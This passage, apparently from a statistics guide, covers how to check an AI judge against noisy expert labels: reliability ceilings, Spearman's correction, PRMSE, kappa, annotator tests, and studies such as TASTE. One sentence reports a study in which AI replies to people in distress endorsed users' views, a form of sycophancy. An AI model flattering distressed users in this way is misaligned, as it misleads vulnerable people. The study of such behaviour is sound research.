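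$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho_Y}$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the labels and $\rho_Y$ is their reliability, the share of their variance that comes from true scores. In the invented project, the average of three experts' labels has a reliability of 0.79, so the highest correlation a judge could reach with that average is √0.79 = 0.89.

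The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because only one side of the comparison, the experts' average, is noisy. Two separate panels of three would correlate at 0.79, since both averages contain errors. If each answer goes to a different set of experts, differences in how severely they grade add to the noise, which lowers the reliability to 0.75 and the ceiling to 0.87.

### A judge as accurate as one expert

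Now suppose the judge's errors are as large as a single expert's and unrelated to the errors of the experts on the panel. The covariance with the label is still $\sigma^2_i$, but the judge's scores vary more than the true scores do. With $\rho_1$ for the reliability of one expert, the correlation becomes

$$r_{\text{human-like}} = \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_Y} = \sqrt{0.56 \times 0.79} = 0.66$$

Two experts' scores correlate at $\rho_1 = 0.56$. This is lower than the human-like level because a single expert's score is noisier than an average of three. Since $\rho_1 \le \rho_Y \le 1$, the three correlations always satisfy $\rho_1 \le \sqrt{\rho_1\rho_Y} \le \sqrt{\rho_Y}$.

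Both levels depend on how many experts the team averages.

| Experts averaged in the label | Human-like judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Agreement between two experts is therefore a fair standard for the judge only when the judge is also compared with one expert at a time. A judge that correlates at 0.56 with the average of three experts is less accurate than a typical expert, even though the usual check would show it agreeing with the experts just as well as they agree with each other.

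The opposite mistake is to correlate each expert with a panel average that includes that expert's own scores. In the invented project this gives 0.84, because the expert's errors are in both sets of scores. A judge would have to be nearly perfect to match it. Correlating each expert with the average of the other two gives 0.63, which is the correct figure for human-level agreement with a two-expert label.

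### When these three experts are the target

If the three experts are a permanent panel, the reliability of their average is the 0.92 calculated earlier, and the ceiling rises to 0.96. If one of the three rated the answers again, those ratings would correlate with the panel's average at about 0.77, compared with 0.66 for an equally good outside expert.

So a judge can score above 0.89 even when the calculation is correct. If the team wrote the judge's instructions from these experts' comments, or fitted the judge to their earlier scores, the judge may have learned their personal preferences. That is useful if the goal is to match these particular experts, but if they were chosen to represent a wider pool, the extra agreement would disappear with a new panel.

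### From correlation to weighted kappa

These figures are correlations, but many teams report quadratic weighted kappa. Uto converts one into the other with an approximation based on Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of scores match in value as well as in order:

$$\kappa_w \approx r \times \frac{2\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

The fraction equals 1 when the judge's scores and the labels have the same average and standard deviation, so the ceilings for kappa and correlation are then the same. Otherwise, the fraction is lower. Suppose a judge ranks the answers perfectly but scores them all 0.9 points too high, which was the average gap in Han and colleagues' study of teacher interviews. Its correlation would still be 0.89, but its weighted kappa would be about 0.54. If its average matched the labels' but its scores had only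 half the labels' standard deviation, its weighted kappa would be 0.71.

Two experts in the invented project typically have a weighted kappa of 0.50 and a correlation of 0.56, because differences in severity lower kappa. A team that mixes the two measures could credit the judge with an advantage that comes only from the choice of statistic.

Kappa also needs categories, so the team has to round the panel's average and usually the judge's scores too. Rounding matters little on a long scale, but in the invented project the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.71 points. Rounding both sides to whole points would lower the ceiling from 0.89 to roughly 0.78. The human-like level would fall only from 0.66 to about 0.63, because a single expert's scores are already whole numbers. A better approach is to let the judge give decimals, leave the panel's average unrounded and report the concordance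 coefficient itself. A team that has to round can simulate the ceiling by drawing true scores and expert errors with the estimated variances, rounding them the way the project does, and calculating kappa.

### Uto's simulation and the essay datasets

Uto's method needs only two scores per essay and no record of who gave them. It assumes that the label is the mean or sum of the raters' scores, that the raters' errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores, and that one rater's errors are unrelated to another's. Because the raters' identities are unknown, it estimates reliability with a version of the intraclass correlation that counts differences in the raters' severity as error.

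To check the formulas, Uto generated 1,000 true scores on a scale from 0 to 10 and simulated two raters scoring each one with random errors. The simulation then compared the estimated ceiling with the kappa of a judge that knew every true score. Each row shows the average of 100 repetitions.

| Standard deviation of rater error | Two raters | Human-like level | Estimated ceiling | Perfect judge's actual kappa |
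|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.749 | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0.563 | 0.806 | 0.797 |

The estimate was about 0.01 too high in every row, probably because of rounding. In a second simulation with random noise levels, the conversion to kappa was off by 0.005 on average. The true scores had a standard deviation of around three points, so the results support the arithmetic for long scales. But Uto simulated independent errors, so the results can't show that real raters' errors are independent. Uto leaves very coarse scales and heavily skewed scores to future work.

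Uto then applied the formulas to two collections of student essays. ASAP has eight essay prompts, with between 723 and 1,805 essays each. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, scored on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary by two raters drawn at random from a pool of 26. Uto trained a scoring model based on BERT, an older kind of language model, and added published results for a stronger model on each collection. These are the average weighted kappas:

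| | Two raters | Human-like level | Ceiling | BERT model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

You can check the ELLIPSE row by hand. If one rater's reliability is 0.50, the average of two raters has a reliability of 2 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67. The ceiling is then √0.67 = 0.82, and the human-like level is √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58. The same calculation works for any published study that reports the correlation between two raters and how many raters contributed to each label.

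On ELLIPSE, whether the BERT model counts as human level depends on the standard. The usual comparison would rate it above human level on five of the six traits, because it exceeded the agreement between raters on those traits, but it fell short of the human-like level on all six. The stronger model, MTAA, exceeded the human-like level on every trait but was still about 0.13 below the ceiling.

The ASAP results differ widely between prompts. NPCR, the stronger model there, exceeded the human-like level on average, but on only five of the eight individual prompts. On the second prompt its agreement was 0.750, below even the 0.814 agreement between the two raters. A team whose answers cover several topics should calculate the levels separately for each topic if it has enough double-scored answers.

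The published results for both stronger models are only roughly comparable with the ceilings. NPCR seems to have used slightly different target scores for most prompts, and MTAA used its own split of training and test essays. All of these models also learned from thousands of human-scored essays, so they may have picked up habits that the raters share. A judge that works from a rubric alone has less opportunity to learn those habits.

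### Shared bias and unequal experts

The formulas count everything the experts have in common as part of the true score, including any bias they share. Suppose all the experts in the invented project prefer long answers, and this preference accounts for 0.10 of the 0.50 true-score variance from the G-study. A judge that ignored length and got everything else right would correlate with the panel's average at √(0.40 / 0.633) = 0.79, while a judge that shared the preference could reach 0.89. The ceiling for agreement with the experts is still 0.89, but it is the wrong standard for a judge that is supposed to be right.

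Scores given after a discussion are no longer independent, so a ceiling calculated from them is too high for a judge meant to match the wider pool of experts. The team should use the scores that experts gave on their own.

Differences in accuracy between experts mostly affect the human-like level. Suppose two of the three experts are careful, with an error variance of 0.10 each, and the third is erratic, with a variance of 1.00. The average error variance is still 0.40, so the ceiling remains 0.89. But a judge as accurate as a careful expert would correlate with the panel's average at 0.81, and one as accurate as the erratic expert at 0.51. "As good as a human expert" therefore means very little unless the team says which expert. The team can see the problem in the correlations between pairs of experts, since the careful experts correlate at 0.83 with each other but at only 0.53 with the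 third. Giving the erratic expert a tenth of the weight of each careful expert would raise the ceiling to 0.96.

The estimated ceiling also depends on which experts rated the shared answers. If the two most careful experts rated all of them while less careful ones rated the rest alone, the reliability estimate reflects only the careful pair, and the ceiling is too high for most of the labels.

The ceiling and the human-like level both depend on how varied the answers are, as does the correlation between experts. Halving the true-score variance would lower the ceiling for a three-expert average to 0.81 and the human-like level to 0.50.

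### An interval for the ceiling

A ceiling estimated from a few double-scored answers is rough. Suppose two experts each score some of the same answers, and the team uses the correlation between their scores to predict the levels for a label that averages three experts' scores. If the observed correlation is 0.56, the approximate 95% intervals are as follows.

| Double-scored answers | Correlation between two experts | Human-like level | Ceiling |
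|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.35 to 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.45 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.86 to 0.91 |

The ceiling is less sensitive to an error in $\rho_1$ than the human-like level is, because averaging and taking a square root both shrink the error's effect. With 200 double-scored answers, a team can be fairly confident that a judge at 0.72 is well below the ceiling, but not that the judge is better than one expert.

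Uto suggests bootstrap intervals but doesn't calculate any. The team can calculate its own by drawing answers at random from the calibration set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the set. It keeps each answer's expert scores and judge score together, then recalculates the reliability, both levels and the judge's correlation. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each figure is its 95% interval. The team should also record the difference between the judge's correlation and the human-like level each time. Both figures come from the same answers, so an interval for their difference is more informative than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

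This procedure doesn't cover the luck of which experts the team recruited, so leaving out each expert in turn is again a useful check.

### Ceilings for yes/no labels

The square-root rule assumes that the judge can give any value. A judge that must answer yes or no does best by giving the verdict that a majority of acceptable experts would give. If a share $P$ of these experts would accept an answer, that judge agrees with a randomly chosen expert with probability $\max(P, 1-P)$. Two randomly chosen experts agree with probability $P^2 + (1-P)^2$.

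Suppose half the answers split the experts 95 to 5 and the other half split them 60 to 40.

| Answers | Perfect judge and a random expert | Two random experts |
|---|---|---|
| Split 95 to 5 | 95% | 90.5% |
| Split 60 to 40 | 60% | 52% |
| All | 77.5% | 71% |

71% is also the human-like level when each label comes from one expert. If the label is the majority verdict of three experts, the ceiling rises to 82% and the human-like level to 74%. Adding two more experts raises the ceiling only to 84%, because the majority of five is still often wrong on a question that divides experts 60 to 40.

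The square-root rule would give too high a ceiling for a yes/no judge here. Suppose that in each half of the set, as many answers lean toward yes as toward no. A single verdict then has a reliability of 0.425, which is also the kappa between two experts. The square root is 0.65, a correlation that a judge could reach by reporting the exact share of experts who would say yes. But a perfect yes/no judge agrees with a random expert 77.5% of the time, and chance agreement is 50%, so its kappa is 0.55.

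If most experts lean toward yes on every answer instead, the perfect judge always says yes. It still agrees with a random expert 77.5% of the time, but its kappa is zero. Such a set can't test whether a judge recognizes bad answers, because most experts would accept every answer in it.

Estimating the ceiling for yes/no labels is harder than calculating it, because the team doesn't know $P$. Using the majority share among three experts makes the ceiling look too high, since three people can't split more evenly than 2 to 1. In the example, that method would give an average of 86% instead of 77.5%. The rate at which pairs of experts agree doesn't have this bias, even with only two experts per answer. If that rate is $A$, the ceiling against a random expert must lie in this range:

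$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

For $A$ = 0.71, the ceiling is between 71% and about 83%. It is 71% if experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every answer, and about 83% if they divide to the same degree on all of them. To find out which is closer to the truth, the team could ask ten or more experts to judge a random sample of the answers.

### Judging AI safety research proposals

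*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI models on a task where human experts often disagree. The benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers.

To get the 77% figure, Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four to each question. The researchers scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter doubted that this was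 enough time to form a considered opinion.

Each reference label comes from one researcher, who had to report strong confidence on both proposals after the discussion and score them at least two points apart. These requirements left 166 pairs. Some proposals appeared in dozens of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the set to 92.

To estimate human accuracy, they used scores from the two researchers who had rated the same question but hadn't discussed it with the researcher who supplied the label. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answered different questions, and often no outside researcher had rated both. For these pairs, they drew a score for each proposal separately, possibly from two different people, and treated the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. Seven pairs tied. On the other 85, the preferences matched the labels 77.4% of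 the time. Counting each tie as half right would give about 75%.

Some people score more severely than others, so Baig and colleagues think that comparing scores from different people makes their 77% estimate slightly too low. But the filters select pairs on which people are likely to agree. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with the labels only 53% of the time. For strongly confident scores after discussion, agreement was 68% on proposals for the same question and 83% with a gap of at least two points, although the 83% came from just 18 comparisons. Baig and colleagues also checked the filters on the same ratings they used to estimate human accuracy, which may have made the 77% a little too high. The estimate also depends on which pairs are dropped, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when they made part of that choice at random.

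The 77% is how often other individual researchers match the label, so a judge at that level does about as well as a person. A judge that knew which proposal most researchers would prefer could probably do better. Discussion may also raise the highest agreement a judge could reach, by removing some of the researchers' errors. In the recorded discussions, about a third of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, finding its text confusing or not knowing of earlier work. Another 44%, which discussion is less likely to resolve, came from different expectations about how a technique would work or different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

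With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 5.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The interval for the human estimate is roughly 68% to 86%. If all the pairs were independent, the 17-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±13 points. But the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. If these dependencies halved the effective sample size, the margin would grow to ±19 points, and the data would no longer rule out equal accuracy.

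Choosing the best of 19 models also favors lucky ones. If all the models had consistent preferences that were unrelated to the researchers' and to one another's, the top score would be about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result is more than luck, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance, which on 92 pairs means between about 40% and 60%. A judge that guesses will usually score in that range, so even the lowest score, about 41%, doesn't show that a model systematically prefers the worse proposals. Telling a 60% judge from a 65% judge would take well over a thousand independent pairs if each judge saw a different set, and somewhat fewer if both judged the same ones.

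## Score the judge against imperfect expert labels

Suppose the judge's scores on the 200 calibration answers in the invented project correlate at 0.70 with the average of the three experts' scores. That average contains the experts' errors, so 0.70 understates the judge's correlation with the true scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904.

### Spearman's correction

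If the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors, noise in the labels multiplies the judge's correlation by the square root of the labels' reliability. Dividing by the same number removes the effect. With $M$ for the judge's score, $T$ for the true score and $Y$ for the label,

$$r_{MT} = \frac{r_{MY}}{\sqrt{\rho_Y}} = \frac{0.70}{\sqrt{0.79}} = 0.79$$

The result is also called the disattenuated correlation, the term Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) use in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*.

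The judge's correlation of 0.70 is above the human-like level of 0.66. Its corrected correlation with the true scores is 0.79, so its scores account for only 62% of the variance in true scores (0.79² ≈ 0.62). A single expert's correlation with the true scores is 0.75, which accounts for 56%. With 200 answers, the judge's corrected correlation has a margin of about ±0.08, so the team can't yet be sure that the judge is better than one expert.

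The formula must use the reliability of the label the judge is compared with. If the team used the reliability of a single expert, 0.56, it would get a corrected figure of 0.94 and think the judge almost perfect. If the three experts are a permanent panel, the reliability of their average is 0.92 and the corrected figure is 0.73.

Spearman's formula can also remove the judge's own inconsistency:

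$$\frac{r_{MY}}{\sqrt{\rho_M\,\rho_Y}}$$

Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.90 between repeated runs on the same answers. The doubly corrected figure is then 0.70 / √(0.90 × 0.79) = 0.83. This is the correlation with true scores that the team could expect if it averaged a great many runs per answer. It helps the team find out whether repeated runs are worth paying for, or whether the judge's and the experts' scores reflect the same quality at all. If the judge will score each answer only once, the team should correct for the experts' unreliability alone, because users will get the noisy scores.

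A corrected correlation can come out above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. The usual reason is a poor estimate of reliability. With 30 double-scored answers, the interval for the ceiling ran from 0.70 to 0.95, so an observed correlation of 0.70 could be corrected to anything from 0.74 to 1.00, and one of 0.80 to as much as 1.14. A value above 1 can also occur when the judge has learned these experts' habits, because its errors are then related to theirs. For example, a correlation of 0.92 with their average would become 0.92 / 0.89 = 1.03. Capping the value at 1 hides the problem, so it is better to report the original value with its interval and look for the cause.

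### PRMSE

Like any correlation, the corrected one ignores severity. PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, counts it, because it uses the judge's scores as they stand:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E(T - M)^2}{\operatorname{var}(T)}$$

The numerator is the judge's average squared distance from the true scores. The denominator is what that distance would be if every answer received the overall average score. PRMSE is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than that average.

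Nobody can observe $T$, but two expert scores per answer are enough to estimate both quantities. Let the two scores be $H_1$ and $H_2$, with average $\bar H$, and let $\sigma^2_e$ be the error variance of one expert. The true score cancels out of $H_1 - H_2$, so the squared difference averages $2\sigma^2_e$, and half the average squared difference across answers estimates $\sigma^2_e$.

The average of two experts equals the true score plus an error with variance $\sigma^2_e/2$. If that error is unrelated to the true score and to the judge's score, it simply adds to the judge's apparent error and to the spread of the labels:

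$$E(\bar H - M)^2 = E(T - M)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2_e \qquad\quad \operatorname{var}(\bar H) = \operatorname{var}(T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2_e$$

Subtracting it from both gives

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E(\bar H - M)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2_e}{\operatorname{var}(\bar H) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2_e}$$

Suppose that in the invented project the squared differences between two experts average 1.00, which makes $\sigma^2_e$ 0.50. The expert averages have a variance of 0.75, and the judge's squared distance from them averages 0.48. PRMSE is then 1 − (0.48 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.54. Ordinary R², calculated as if the expert averages were the truth, would be 1 − 0.48 / 0.75 = 0.36.

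Casabianca and colleagues also write PRMSE in a form that separates the reasons for a low value:

$$\text{PRMSE} = r_{MT}^2 - \frac{(\mu_M - \mu_T)^2}{\operatorname{var}(T)} - \frac{(r_{MT}\,\sigma_T - \sigma_M)^2}{\operatorname{var}(T)}$$

The subtracted terms penalize a wrong average and a wrong spread. The judge in the example scores 0.2 points too low on average, so the penalty is 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08, which accounts for the drop from 0.62 to 0.54. A gap of 0.9 points, like the one in Han and colleagues' interview study, would make the penalty 1.62 and lower PRMSE to −1.00.

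The last term is zero only when the judge's standard deviation is $r_{MT}\,\sigma_T$, which for the judge in the example is 0.79 × 0.71 = 0.56 points. An imperfect judge therefore gets its highest PRMSE when its scores vary somewhat less than the true scores, though too little variation also lowers PRMSE. PRMSE thus penalizes individual experts, whose scores vary more than the true scores. In the invented project, a single expert's error variance is 0.50, equal to the true-score variance, so that expert's scores have a PRMSE of 0. The average of three experts' scores has a PRMSE of 0.67.

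Teams often have two scores for only some of the answers. The documentation page RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, for an open-source program that evaluates scoring systems, gives a general version. With $c_i$ expert scores for answer $i$ and $N$ answers, the judge's mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i c_i}\left(\sum_i c_i(\bar H_i - M_i)^2 - N\sigma^2_e\right)$$

An answer with $c_i$ scores has a label error variance of $\sigma^2_e / c_i$. Weighting the answer by $c_i$ cancels the division, so the formula subtracts the same $\sigma^2_e$ for every answer. A similar formula gives the true-score variance. The team can estimate $\sigma^2_e$ from the answers with several scores. Those answers also count for more in the result, so the team should choose at random which answers get several scores.

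### Testing PRMSE with simulated raters

PRMSE comes from educational measurement, where researchers at the testing organization ETS developed much of it. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) argued for it with a simulation. They generated true scores for 10,000 responses on a scale from 1 to 6, then added random errors to simulate 200 human raters and 25 automated systems. They divided the raters into four groups of 50, and the correlation between two raters' scores was 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 or 0.80, depending on the group.

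They took one system with an R² of 0.80 against the true scores and evaluated it against pairs of raters from each group. Although the system's scores stayed the same, its R² against the pair's average ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, and its average correlation rose from 0.69 with the noisiest group to 0.86 with the most consistent one. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

Noisy labels also distort comparisons between systems. When Loukina and colleagues assigned a different pair of raters to each of the 25 systems, the usual measures could not reliably separate the medium, good and near-perfect ones. Ranking by PRMSE gave the correct order. Averaging ratings from more people would also have helped, but stable estimates needed at least ten extra ratings per response.

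The simulated conditions favored PRMSE because the raters' errors were random, independent and equally large for every response. Real experts are often less consistent on hard answers, and Loukina and colleagues leave that case to future work.

PRMSE also needs a lot of data. The table shows how much its values for that same kind of system varied when Loukina and colleagues recalculated it with different pairs of raters.

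| Correlation between two raters | 100 double-scored responses | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

They recommend double-scoring at least 1,000 responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65, whatever percentage of the set that is. With 100 responses and the noisiest raters, some values reached about 1.6, because the calculation had subtracted more rater error than the data contained.

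The invented project is too small by this standard. Its experts correlate at 0.56 and it has 200 answers, so its PRMSE of 0.54 could easily be off by 0.1 or more, even though a third score per answer helps somewhat. A bootstrap interval would show this uncertainty.

### How high should PRMSE be?

Casabianca and colleagues looked for a minimum by deliberately making one automated score worse and measuring the effect on students' results. They used an English test taken by 11,532 school students. One task, describing a picture, was scored from 0 to 2, and its automated score had a PRMSE of 0.986. They added noise to that score, shifted its average or changed its spread, and recalculated the students' final scores each time.

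With the original automated score, final scores differed from those based on human ratings by about 2.5 points, on a scale where students' scores had a standard deviation of about 60. Adding enough noise to lower PRMSE to 0.46 raised the difference to 6.7 points. On a shortened test, where the picture task counted for about 9% of the possible points instead of 5%, the difference was 16.7 points, more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Shifting the average had much less effect. One shift that lowered PRMSE to 0.66 moved final scores on the full test by only 2.9 points, probably because the test's scaling absorbed most of it. A team that releases every answer scoring 4 or more has no such scaling to absorb a shift.

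They suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum unless other evidence supports the scores. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, the decision should also depend on the stakes and on how much the automated score contributes to the result. The evidence is one task on which two human ratings correlated at 0.82. In the invented project, the average of three experts would fall just short of 0.70. A judge below the minimum may therefore still be better than the available alternative, although that doesn't make its scores accurate.

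They also mention an item with a PRMSE of 0.25 and a weighted kappa of 0.86. The formulas don't allow that combination if both figures come from the same responses, so the double-scored responses probably differed from the rest. A team that sees such a conflict should check how it chose the responses for double scoring.

### The older rules of thumb

Many scoring projects still rely on guidelines that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. As Casabianca and colleagues summarize them, the agreement between automated and human scores, measured by weighted kappa or correlation, should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The average automated and human scores should also differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. The threshold is 0.70 because its square is about a half, so the scoring model accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores and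 the rest is error.

The same judge can pass or fail the 0.70 rule depending on which labels it is scored against. In the invented project, a judge that correlates at 0.90 with the true scores would correlate at 0.67 with one expert and at 0.80 with the average of three.

The rule about the difference is meant to allow for noisy labels, but it allows too much. If two experts correlate at $\rho_1$, a judge correlates with one expert at $r_{MT}\sqrt{\rho_1}$. Setting this 0.10 below $\rho_1$ gives the weakest judge that would pass:

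| Correlation between two experts | Lowest correlation with true scores that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.16 | 0.15 |

The more the experts disagree, the worse a judge can be and still pass. Comparing the judge with an average of experts makes the rule even easier to satisfy. In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, the same system's correlation exceeded the correlation between two raters by 0.05 when the raters were consistent and by 0.30 when they were noisy. Some near-perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones on this measure simply because the near-perfect systems had more consistent raters.

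### Sixteen managers and one judge

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an automated judge to score business advice written by AI. To validate the judge, they had 16 practicing managers rate the responses to ten decision scenarios from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as how well the advice was justified. The judge rated the same responses.

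The managers hardly agreed with one another, with a mean rank correlation of 0.158 across all 120 pairs. The judge correlated at 0.715 with the managers' average, and Ozturk Birim and colleagues concluded that it agrees with expert opinion more consistently than the experts agree with one another.

But the judge faced an average of 16 people, in which most individual quirks cancel, while each manager faced one other manager, quirks included. To be fair to the managers, one would leave each of them out in turn and correlate that person with the average of the other 15. The study gives no such figure, but the formula for the human-like level provides an estimate. If one manager has a reliability of 0.158, the average of 15 has a reliability of

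$$\frac{15 \times 0.158}{1 + 14 \times 0.158} = 0.74$$

and a left-out manager should correlate with it at about √(0.158 × 0.74) = 0.34. This is rough, since it treats the managers as equally accurate and rank correlations as ordinary ones. The judge is still well ahead, so the conclusion probably survives, but about a third of its apparent lead came from the easier comparison.

Other results from the study are less favorable. The managers gave an average of 4.58 out of 5, which left little room for differences between responses and probably explains some of their low agreement. The judge averaged 3.53 and was within one point of the managers' average on only 57.5% of ratings. Its correlation was 0.92 for the quality of the justification but 0.53 for how actionable the advice was. With ten scenarios per criterion, the lower figure could be due to chance.

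### Giving the judge and an expert the same reference

A fair comparison between the judge and a human expert needs at least three experts who rated the same answers. The team leaves out one expert, averages the others' ratings, and correlates both the judge's and the left-out expert's ratings with that average. It repeats this for every expert and averages the differences between the two correlations.

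In the invented project, a left-out expert correlates with the average of the other two at 0.63. The judge, whose corrected correlation is 0.79, would correlate with that average at 0.67. Noise in the average affects both figures equally, so we can see which is higher without correcting for it. But with 200 answers, the 0.04 difference has a margin of about ±0.09 for one left-out expert. Averaging over three experts narrows the margin only somewhat, so the judge may be slightly better or slightly worse than an expert.

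If the level of the scores matters, the team can make the same comparison with squared distances.

The left-out person also has to come from the population the team cares about. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to people in distress. Two AI judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters on what the replies did. But when both trained raters found that a reply endorsed the user's view of events, a majority of lay raters noticed it only 60% of the time. A judge could beat a left-out lay rater on that task and still do worse than a clinically trained one.

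### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the left-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. The test requires at least three human annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one expert and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that expert is closer to the other experts. For categories, closeness is the share of the other experts who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is measured by the root mean squared distance from their scores. For example, the left-out expert might give an answer a 2, while the two other experts give it a 4 and the judge gives it a 3. The judge wins that item because it is one point away from the others and the left-out expert is two points away. A tie counts as a success for both.

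Let $p^{J}_j$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as expert $j$, and $p^{E}_j$ the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: p^{J}_j \le p^{E}_j - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1: p^{J}_j > p^{E}_j - \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. For each item, $d$ is 1 if only the expert succeeds, −1 if only the judge does and 0 for a tie. A t-test then checks whether the average of $d$ is clearly below $\varepsilon$:

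$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

The team repeats this for every expert and adjusts the p-values for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is valid even though the tests share data. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Calderon and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice of tolerance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 answers the judge is closer on 32, the left-out expert is closer on 35, and they tie on 33. Then $\bar d$ is 0.03 and $s_d$ is 0.82.

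| Tolerance | t | One-sided p-value | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.07 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.1 | −0.85 | 0.20 | No |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | No |

If the other two experts give similar results, the judge still passes at 0.2 after the adjustment for multiple testing, even though the expert was closer more often than the judge was. Passing at that setting means the judge is not much worse than an expert, but it doesn't show that the judge is as good.

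The published experiments applied the test to six models from 2024 and earlier on ten datasets. Most of the best judges passed at a tolerance of 0.2 with fewer than 100 items. At 0.1, the best judge never passed on three datasets, however many items the researchers used. Those were the three datasets that experts had labeled, so passing on expert work depended on the more generous tolerance. A lower price is a reason to accept a slightly worse judge, but errors in expert work often do the most harm. Before seeing any results, the team should decide how much worse a judge it can accept.

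The item-by-item measure can also mislead when most items get the same score. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, Mistral 7B had the highest average share of items on which the judge did at least as well as a human rater, at 0.62, although its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the human ones. GPT-4o had a share of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the imbalance in the scores. Neither model passed without worked examples in its prompt, but a team should still look at the correlation too.

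### A newer test without a fixed panel

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped create the original test, criticize it and propose a replacement in *AltRA-Test*. They object that the original requires the same annotators to label every item, which rules out most crowdsourced data and 11 of their own 20 datasets. They also suspect that it wastes information by splitting the data by annotator.

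Their test repeatedly draws items at random, picks three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's. It then compares agreement within the mixed trio to agreement among the humans, using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters. The judge passes if the drop in agreement is reliably smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement. In the invented project, human agreement is about 0.50, so the mixed trio's agreement could drop to 0.45. Two of the trio's three pairs include the judge, so a judge that agrees with individual experts at roughly 0.43 would reach that limit.

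In simulations with 200 items, the new test passed 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the more accurate ones. At any rate of wrongly passing worse judges, it passed more of the better ones than the original test did. One real dataset, of photographs with known labels, allowed a direct check. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average human, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Across all the datasets, judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 cases.

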